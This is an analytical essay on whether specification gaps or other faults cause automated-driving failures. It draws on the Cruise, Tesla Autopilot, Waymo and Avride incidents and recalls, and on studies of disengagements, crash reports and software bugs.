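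A missing requirement may still have contributed, because another rule could have prevented the dragging without better perception. The software already treated everything it hit, except vehicles and other large objects, as a possible person. Cruise could have required the car to stay still after any such collision until a remote employee had checked the surroundings. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still pulling over. Koopman thinks a short wait for them is justified, even if it blocks traffic, and suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced the design.

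The pullover rule could be unsafe even when the software locates the impact correctly. If a car clipped a pedestrian with its side and she fell in front of a rear wheel, the software could correctly record a side impact, pull over as required and run over her. The redactions make it unclear whether Cruise's rules had an exception for this. The evidence for a missing requirement is therefore fairly strong, but weaker than in Tempe, where the NTSB described the relevant rules in full.

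The first impact is harder to judge. To avoid it by braking, the car had to send the brake command at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when the woman landed in its lane. It sent the command 0.25 seconds before impact. Even a very fast system needs some time to react, so the car would realistically have had to anticipate the collision to avoid it.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi was then about 23 m from the point of the second impact and moving at 7.9 m/s. If it had waited one second and then braked at a gentle 3 m/s², it would have stopped about 5 m short of that point. But the software did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian when it planned the robotaxi's path. That may have been another gap in the requirements, although the published evidence isn't enough to tell whether Cruise had required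 such predictions.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact either. Koopman objects that the analysis switches between human and machine standards, and that the robotaxi had sped up while the woman was still crossing its lane. Koopman and Exponent agree more closely about the dragging. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

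### Autopilot outside its intended roads

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, which makes it a Level 2 system under SAE J3016. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering function on limited-access highways, where vehicles enter and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses the road, but Autopilot did not enforce this limit.

On May 7, 2016, a Model S was using Autopilot on a highway near Williston, Florida, where other vehicles could cross. A truck turned left in front of it. The car hit the trailer at 119 km/h and passed underneath, killing the car's driver. On March 1, 2019, a Model 3 using Autopilot in Delray Beach, Florida, hit a truck crossing another such road. The car's driver also died.

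In its 2017 report on Williston, the safety board found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The system did not slow the car or warn the driver. The board identified the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention because he relied too much on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla advised against. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions for which they were designed.

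The board reached a similar conclusion about the Delray Beach crash in 2020, and this time it named Tesla's failure to restrict the system's use as a contributing factor. It also criticized NHTSA for having no method to verify that manufacturers had built in such safeguards.

Tesla held that limits of this kind do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. This fits how J3016 divides the work between driver and system. If the driver counts as part of the system, as with Uber's operator, perfect supervision would probably have prevented both crashes or at least made them less severe. But Tesla could anticipate that some drivers would ignore the manual, and it could have used the car's map and satellite positioning to check the type of road.

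For Autopilot alone, the answer is almost certainly no, because Tesla had not designed it to detect crossing trucks, so it could work as intended and still drive into one. It is less certain that a requirement to enforce the limit would have saved the two drivers. The requirement would have kept Autopilot off on those roads, and the drivers might then have watched the road more closely, but a truck would still have pulled out in front of a fast car.

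In March 2018, a Model X using Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. Tesla intended Autopilot for this kind of road, so restricting it to such roads would not have helped. The board attributed the steering error to the system's limitations and also cited the driver's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. If Tesla required Autopilot to stay in its lane where the markings diverged, meeting that requirement would have prevented the crash. Without the detailed requirements, nobody outside the company can tell whether Autopilot failed to meet such a requirement or Tesla never set one.

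## What robotaxi recall filings from 2024 to 2026 say about missing requirements

Outsiders can learn a little more about what a company's software was supposed to do from its recall filings. When a manufacturer in the United States decides that its vehicles or software have a safety defect, it has to file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the events that led to the recall, and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is often a software update that the company installs on its own cars.

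Knowing what the car detected before it did the wrong thing helps to classify the defect. If it detected deep water and drove on, better perception would not have helped, and the required response was probably missing or wrong. If it never detected the water, the requirements may have been fine.

### Gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's robotaxis over incidents that included collisions with gates and with chains strung across the road. It listed seven such collisions, and Waymo later reported nine more, the last in December 2024. No one was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes the collisions either to how the cars detected the barriers or to how they responded after detecting them.

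This wording makes the defect impossible to classify. A camera can easily miss a thin chain, which would be a perception error. But if the software detected the chain and treated it like a twig that the car could push aside, the error was in its response. The stated remedy, "a new software update", is consistent with either error.

Waymo had updated the whole fleet by December 26, 2024, but did not decide on the recall until May 2025, to meet its reporting obligations. It wrote that it was already working on the problem when NHTSA's investigation began.

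### School buses and a rule about blocking traffic

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, explains why in unusual detail.

Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could treat the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to clear the way. The rule was already in place, but this behavior appeared only with a software release dated August 20, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions.

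Each requirement is sensible on its own, but the software prioritized the wrong one in this situation. The remedy gives priority to staying stopped for the bus.

The conflict between the rules may not be the whole explanation. If the software predicted that the car was blocking the bus that was picking up children, it was probably wrong, because that bus did not need the road cleared. A more accurate prediction would have prevented the conflict. If the car was blocking a city bus behind it, the prediction may have been right, and only a better order of priorities could have helped. Waymo allows for both cases but does not say how often each occurred. As with Uber's software in Tempe, the rules were safe only while another part of the system worked correctly.

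The defect was also a regression, meaning an update broke something that had worked before. Waymo does not say whether a learned component makes the predictions, but retraining one could also cause a regression. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped for the bus would have missed the defect.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. The company updated all the cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

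### Whether the school-bus fix worked

The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Another incident happened on January 12, 2026, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it.

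An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but the assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past.

The recalled defect does not explain this incident, because the car stayed where it was until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer, so changing the order of the two rules would not have prevented it. Waymo could instead require a car to wait whenever its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. However, a car that mistook another sign for a stop arm might then get stuck, even though remote assistants are there to resolve such doubts.

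On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on November 17, 2025. In Austin alone, the school district documented 19 incidents during the 2025 school year, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's opening document, notes that the total count is not public and that the inquiry is not a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

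The update may have made incidents less frequent even though most came after it, because the period after it was probably much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the start of the inquiry, the period after the update includes perhaps 36 weeks of school. At one incident a week before the update and one every three weeks afterwards, there would be nine before and 12 after, even though the rate had fallen by two thirds. But if the update had removed every cause, there should have been almost no incidents after it.

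### Floods

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

This is the clearest case of a faulty response, because the car had detected the hazard. Waymo may have specified the wrong response or none at all. The company limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", so its cars may have responded properly on slower streets. Perhaps the engineers made the software less likely to stop on fast roads, where another driver might hit the car from behind.

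NHTSA's acknowledgment letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), describes only a car that may slow and then drive into standing water, and does not mention that the car had detected the water. Someone who classified recalls from these letters could easily mistake this one for a perception failure.

Waymo narrowed the ODD as an interim remedy. On the day of the incident, it changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. NHTSA recorded this as an interim measure and required an amended report describing the final remedy.

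Narrowing the ODD is quick because the cars don't have to learn any new behavior. But weather restrictions can only reduce the chance of encountering a flood, which a burst pipe can also cause on a dry day, so the cars still need to respond correctly when they encounter one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering some riders freeway trips in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025 (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*, 2025). In six incidents in Phoenix the following April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognize and respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

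In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations, joined by "and/or": the cars wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards, or they did not recognize the construction zone. The first is a problem of priorities, as when a car recognizes the cones but drives between them to avoid a slow truck, while the second is a problem of perception. Waymo states that the cars did not recognize the signs in the Phoenix incidents, but it leaves both explanations open for the Bay Area.

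In the first version of the filing, submitted on June 17, Waymo promised better performance around construction zones but gave little detail. The amended version of July 2 lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for them over other hazards, and a lower speed when a car detects that it may be inside one. The lower speed addresses a further gap, since some cars had continued at speed after entering a zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished updating the fleet on June 29. There had been no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

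More cars entered closed lanes that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

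California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents, the department acted because three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately holding back traffic. The DMV called the cars' freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its freeway service nationwide and, on November 19, filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and Waymo is still working on a final one. It reported no collisions or injuries.

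In California, the ODD is also part of the permit. Waymo said in a letter to the state's utilities commission that the DMV approved an expanded ODD for its cars in November 2025. A year later, the DMV removed freeways from the ODD.

The freeway exclusion is easier to enforce than the flood exclusion because every freeway is on the map and the dispatch software can avoid them all. But it doesn't improve the cars' ability to recognize a closed lane, which they also need on city streets.

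Waymo has not explained publicly why the June update was not enough. The update may have improved recognition too little, which would be a performance insufficiency. Or the autumn closures may have involved arrangements of cones and vehicles that the requirements did not cover. The number of closures the cars handled correctly would help show how reliable they had become, but Waymo has published only the number of failures.

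### Hand signals and lane changes

Waymo filed a second recall on November 19, for intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already finished updating the software on November 6.

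The published description suggests that the engineers left out a requirement that an officer's instruction stays in force while the officer is hidden. If they had specified only that the car must follow the signals it can see, the software would have had no instruction to follow once a truck blocked the car's view of the officer. They may instead have specified the right behavior, and the software lost track of the officer by mistake.

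In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving company that works with Uber, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record describes cars that changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones, or hit objects that partly blocked the lane. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat, and one crash caused a minor injury. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. It was to update all of them by the end of the month.

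An Avride car should obviously not change lanes into another car, so the crashes most likely happened because the software did not carry out this known requirement well enough. But a specification can still be wrong in its details. NHTSA said the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". If the engineers had set the software to accept gaps of 5 m when it needed 15 m, it could have been too assertive while doing exactly what they specified. Avride said that its incidents had steadily declined relative to the distance driven.

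### How the defects compare

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Most likely type of defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | Hit barriers | Detection or response; the filing does not settle which |
| School buses | 3,067 | Drove on before the bus had finished | Conflict between requirements, exposed by an update |
| Floods | 3,791 | Detected water and slowed but did not stop | Missing or wrong response |
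| Construction zones | 3,871 | Passed closure signs and drove between cones | Failed recognition, probably also wrong priorities |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes | Unclear |
| Hand signals | 4,488 | Collided after losing sight of an officer | Possibly a missing requirement |
| Avride's lane changes | 223 | Moved over without yielding or enough distance | Poor execution of a known requirement |

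Waymo's own descriptions suggest that wrong responses or priorities led to the recalls for school buses and floods, and contributed to the one for construction zones. These three recalls are a substantial share of a small collection, but they don't establish that problems with requirements cause most failures. The construction-zone recall also involved failed recognition, and wrong predictions may have contributed to the school-bus incidents.

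### Why the filings are limited evidence

Companies write their own recall filings, and their wording can differ greatly from a regulator's. Waymo attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances, while the DMV called them "recurring incursions". The form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in its filings on gates, school buses, floods and construction zones. Readers have to infer the cause from the description of the defect, the chronology and the remedy.

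The filings also don't give failure rates. The number of recalled vehicles is roughly the number that run the software, and Waymo lists 100% of them as defective even when only a few did anything wrong. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 school-bus citations, which fell within about seven weeks, amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally would be more useful, but calculating it requires knowing how many stopped buses they met.

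Recalls are also a biased sample of failures. A stop-arm camera records cars that illegally pass the school bus, but if a detector briefly misses a pedestrian, there may be no record outside the company. Developers can also correct many perception errors in routine updates without filing a recall. Serious incidents may be missing too. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA and the safety board opened investigations, but none of the recalls described here concerns that crash.

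Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as reporting twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, which matches the 92% reduction given earlier. These figures can be correct even if the recalled defects are serious, because illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash.

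Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do this before it decided on the recall, and the company said it believed its updated cars did better than human drivers. To check this claim, outsiders would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered and how many they passed.

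## How much failure comes from specification gaps

Seven robotaxi recalls are too few to show what causes most failures. Larger collections of failures offer evidence on what safety engineers have long suspected, that software does harm more often because someone specified the wrong thing than because a programmer made a mistake. The question here is whether specification gaps are still the main source of failure when software learns its behavior from data.

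The "main" source of failure can mean the most common, the most harmful or the hardest to remove, and these may be different sources. Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector fix 100 problems in a year. In 70 of them, a coding error kept the program from starting, and a programmer fixed each one within an hour. In 28, the detector missed people in the rain. The last two came from a labeling guideline that left out wheelchair users, and correcting them took months because labelers had to recheck every image. Coding errors were the most common problem, missing people in the rain probably did the most harm, and the guideline problems took the most work per correction.

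### Disengagement and crash reports

California requires companies testing automated cars on its roads to report disengagements, in which a car leaves automated mode because its technology has failed or the test driver has to take over for safety. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* mentions critics who say the definition lets companies withhold information. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) explains that either the system or the driver can decide that continuing is unsafe. A cautious driver will therefore produce more disengagements than a bold one in the same car.

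*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann et al., 2024) sorts more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 by cause. Functional insufficiencies, which in ISO 21448 include specification and performance insufficiencies, caused five times as many disengagements as hardware and software faults did. The paper counts a hardware or software fault only if the company clearly reported one, so the true ratio may be lower.

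Fu and colleagues did not separate the two kinds of insufficiency, so the ratio supports the claim less strongly than it appears to. If a share s of the insufficiencies are specification gaps, then with one fault for every five insufficiencies, gaps make up 5s/6 of all faults and insufficiencies combined. That is more than half only if s exceeds 60%, and the study does not show whether it does.

Fu and colleagues also watched 32 public videos of road tests, a little over ten hours of footage, and compared the road with what the car's display showed. They found 71 situations in which the system misjudged its surroundings or planned badly, about one every nine minutes. In 62 of them, a hazard or collision could have followed if the driver had not intervened or other road users had behaved differently. However, a viewer can't tell whether an object is missing from the display because of poor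 training data or a bug in the tracking code.

Automated analysis of the reports doesn't solve this problem. In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) used software to group the 2023 disengagements by the wording of their descriptions, then assigned each group a cause by hand. If a company describes every takeover as a perception problem, grouping the descriptions can't reveal a missing requirement.

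Crash reports have a similar limitation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, analyzed 322 California crashes in which the car was driving itself and identified 24 types by how the vehicles were moving beforehand. For crashes at intersections, the significant causes they found were "habitual violations" and "expectations of certain behavior". These categories describe conduct on the road, not the software's requirements. The automated cars were most often damaged at the rear. A car hit from behind would look the same in these data whether it braked for a shadow because of a perception error or braked needlessly hard because its engineers had specified it.

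### What bug records leave out

Bug records show more of what happens inside the software. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source automated driving systems. For each bug, two researchers separately read the code change that fixed it and the developers' discussion. These are the root causes they found, with the number of bugs that affected driving, for example the car's speed, lane position or planned path:

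| Root cause | All bugs | Bugs that affected driving |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 139 | 70 |
| Incorrect configuration | 136 | 5 |
| Incorrect documentation | 49 | 0 |
| Incorrect assignment of a variable | 47 | 17 |
| Incorrect condition | 30 | 17 |
| Missing condition check | 20 | 9 |
| Everything else | 78 | 22 |

Configuration errors are almost as common as incorrect algorithms. But most only kept the software from compiling or installing, and they account for 5 of the 140 bugs that affected driving.

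None of the study's 13 root causes is a missing requirement or poor training data. The category called "data" refers to data structures in the code. The study was also likely to miss specification gaps because the researchers searched for code changes with words such as "fix" or "bug" in the title or tags. If developers realize that nobody specified what the car should do at a broken traffic light and add that behavior, they may well call the change a new feature, which would keep it out of the sample. The study therefore can't show how common specification gaps are, but it does show that ordinary coding errors are common and can affect driving.

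Other studies confirm that such errors persist. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) matched types of fix in the same two systems with 2,473 instances of symptoms, 364 of which involved corrections to how data moves through the program. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system. About 31% concerned the interface with particular car models, and 26% planning and control.

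Learned components add their own kinds of error. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) first took a random sample of 100 bug-related reports and code changes from software projects that use neural networks. Because 97 of these concerned generic programming errors, the researchers then searched for items that contained deep learning vocabulary. They analyzed 1,059 code changes, bug reports and online questions, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners.

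Interviewees mentioned too little training data 14 times and wrong labels 12 times, but the written records contained no cases of too little data and one of wrong labels. This makes sense, because people online can explain an error message but can't supply, for example, 10,000 missing images of children. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) uses the same list of fault types but identifies faults by comparing source code before and after a fix, a method that will also tend to miss problems that developers solved by collecting better data.

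Humbatova and colleagues then asked another 21 developers and researchers about each type of fault:

| Type of fault | Had encountered it | Rated it critical | Rated the effort high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Preparation of training data | 86% | 28% | 33% |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate | 86% | 11% | 44% |
| Training process | 68% | 46% | 54% |
| Wrong shape of a data array | 67% | 21% | 0% |

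Training data comes first in all three columns, which roughly correspond to number, harm and difficulty. Some problems with training data are not specification gaps, however, which weakens this as evidence for the claim. A dataset without children may be a specification gap, since it may satisfy every written requirement, but a label that violates the guideline is a mistake in following an instruction. The survey also asked whether people had ever encountered a type of fault, not how often, and it relied on their own judgment of severity.

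### What practitioners report

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, who worked on projects such as cancer detection and road safety. Of these practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data leads to a series of later ones, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

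The most common trigger, which affected 55% of the practitioners, was a physical world messier than the training data. In one road-safety project, the system could miss traffic violations if the weather moved a camera slightly. Cascades also occurred because developers knew too little about the field where the model would be used, which 43% had experienced. One team that predicted where poachers would strike learned from wildlife patrols only after deployment that its data lacked most past attacks.

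The cascades that began with the physical world could take two or three years to appear, almost always after the system was in use. This delay supports the claim if "main" means hardest to remove. The 92% is weak evidence of how many failures came from data, because it is the share of people who remembered at least one data cascade, however many coding errors they had forgotten. Only four of the 53 people worked in public safety, the category that included self-driving cars.

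*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organizations. In 13 of the organizations, teams built the model first and designed a product around it later. One team could not decide which data to include because nobody had made clear where the model was supposed to work. When teams did receive model requirements, these rarely covered more than accuracy and data security. One participant said that labeling companies given the same unclear specification disagreed widely on the labels.

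Missing requirements thus seem common, at least in these organizations, but the study did not count the failures they caused. A team given only an accuracy target may still guess correctly what else the product needs.

### Failures in ordinary situations

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's center for transportation technology, as saying that about 95% of disengagements and accidents with automated vehicles happen in situations that are routine for humans. The article gives no data for this figure. If the estimate is right, specification gaps may not cause most failures, because one might expect failures from such gaps mainly in situations that engineers had not considered.

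Requirements probably cover most routine situations, so the estimate counts against the claim. But people also tend not to write down what every driver knows. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. Human drivers can usually work out whose turn it is. The 2020 version of PAS 1883 has no entry for traffic lights that are not working, so engineers who relied on that list could easily have overlooked the situation.

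Simulation gives firmer evidence that a system can fail in a familiar situation. Fu and colleagues tested Apollo, openpilot and a version of Autoware on the same simulated drives through a city intersection, in clear weather and good light. They recorded 42 wrong outputs, of which 23 were missed objects. In one run Apollo, the most capable of the three, detected a fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware detected the same cyclist earlier. A cyclist at an intersection is a foreseeable case for a system meant for city streets.

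Some errors will remain no matter how complete the requirements are, because a model can fail even on cases that its requirements and training data both covered. The detector in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, missed a few people in the simple scenes for which its developers had specified and trained it.

### The requirement that someone writes afterwards

After any failure, someone can write a requirement that would have forbidden it. Once Apollo has missed the cyclist, an engineer can write "detect cyclists who cross at more than 25 km/h" and point out that this requirement did not exist before. If the lack of such a requirement counts as a specification gap, every failure comes from one by definition. Under a very general requirement, such as "detect every road user", no miss comes from a specification gap, because every miss violates the requirement.

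*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated incident that could go into almost any category. A self-driving car stopped inside a roundabout, where another vehicle could have hit it from behind. One of the car's neural networks uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the car should brake. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red light to raise this estimate to about 0.2, which was above the software's threshold of 0.1, so the car braked. The car drove on when the researchers removed the truck from the simulation, and also when they kept the truck but raised the threshold to 0.5.

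Feng and colleagues call the threshold a misconfiguration. One could equally blame the network for confusing a truck with a traffic light, or a missing requirement to limit unnecessary stops. Changing the threshold is the easiest fix but perhaps not the best, since the car might then ignore a real red light if the network's estimate for it was only 0.4.

The researchers tested their method on 144 simulated accidents and found a misconfiguration behind each one. This result was almost guaranteed, because they had defined the cause of an accident as a triggering object together with a misconfiguration. Similarly, someone who writes a new requirement after every accident will, by definition, find a specification gap each time.

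Access to the code and recordings, which provide far more information than a short disengagement report, doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, had AI agents diagnose 12 past incidents from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. In ten cases, the agents' three best hypotheses included the file that contained the fault. Two experts compared the hypotheses with the engineers' fixes. One expert accepted at least one hypothesis in nine cases, and the other in four. In three cases the agents had found the right file, but neither expert accepted their explanation of what went wrong.

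### A usable criterion

The claim becomes testable if coders consider only the requirements that existed before the failure. They could use this rule:

*A failure counts as a specification gap only if the requirements, as written before the event, permitted the behavior.*

The requirements include the ODD, the data requirements, the labeling guideline and the performance limits, in the versions that applied on the day of the accident. They have to be specific enough for a tester to use without knowing about the accident, so "drive safely" does not qualify. A situation the requirements don't mention counts as permitted, since omitting a situation is one way to create a gap. But under this rule, every failure by a team that writes nothing down would be a specification gap, so coders should list that team's failures separately. If a company keeps the documents secret, coders should enter "unknown".

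When a requirement sets a numerical limit, coders should look at the rate of failure rather than the single failure behind an accident. Suppose the pedestrian detector may miss one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, and a car hits someone it missed. A single miss does not break this limit, so judging the miss alone would seem to make every such accident a gap. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 2,000, it violates its requirement, and the accident is not a gap. If it stays within the limit but the resulting number of accidents is unacceptable, the engineers set the wrong limit, which is a gap. If that number is acceptable, the accident is part of the risk the engineers knowingly took, and is neither a gap nor a violation.

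The rule can change how one codes three examples from the studies. The requirements in this table are hypothetical:

| Example | Original coding | Not a gap if the requirements said | A gap if the requirements said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the red truck (Feng and colleagues) | Misconfiguration | Stop in a roundabout only for a red light or an obstacle | Brake when the estimate exceeds 0.1 |
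| Missing condition check (Garcia and colleagues) | Coding error | Check this condition | Nothing about this condition |
| Missed object at a city intersection (Fu and colleagues) | Functional insufficiency | Detect road users at city intersections | Detect road users on highways, with nothing to keep the system off city streets |

Recoding one example barely changes a total, but recoding every similar example can change it a lot. Feng and colleagues' total of zero specification gaps in 144 accidents could become any number, because they describe the software's settings but not the requirements behind them.

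In Garcia and colleagues' study, the count of specification gaps also starts at zero. If all 20 missing condition checks were gaps, they would make up 4% of the 499 bugs, and adding the 139 incorrect algorithms would raise the share to 32%. Among the 140 bugs that affected driving, a rough indication of harm, these two categories account for 79, or 56%. A coder who counted both categories as gaps could therefore conclude that specification gaps are the main cause of driving problems, while one who found that the written requirements had forbidden all of this behavior would report no gaps.

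The failures at the simulated intersection can be recoded more confidently, because Fu and colleagues state each system's ODD. Apollo is for urban driving, the Autoware version is for parking, and openpilot is for highways. The parking and highway systems produced 33 of the 42 wrong outputs, including 21 of the 23 missed objects. Their ODDs did not require them to handle a city intersection, so if the rule is applied literally, these 33 outputs (79% of the total) are specification gaps.

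But the researchers had put those two systems at the intersection on purpose, so a coder who wants to count failures in intended use should leave them out and count only Apollo's nine wrong outputs. If Apollo's requirements included detecting and tracking road users in the city, as one would expect, none of the nine came from a specification gap, and the share of failures from gaps falls from 79% to zero. The 24 errors by openpilot would count again if a customer had switched it on at that intersection and no requirement had kept it off such roads, as with Tesla's Autopilot in Florida.
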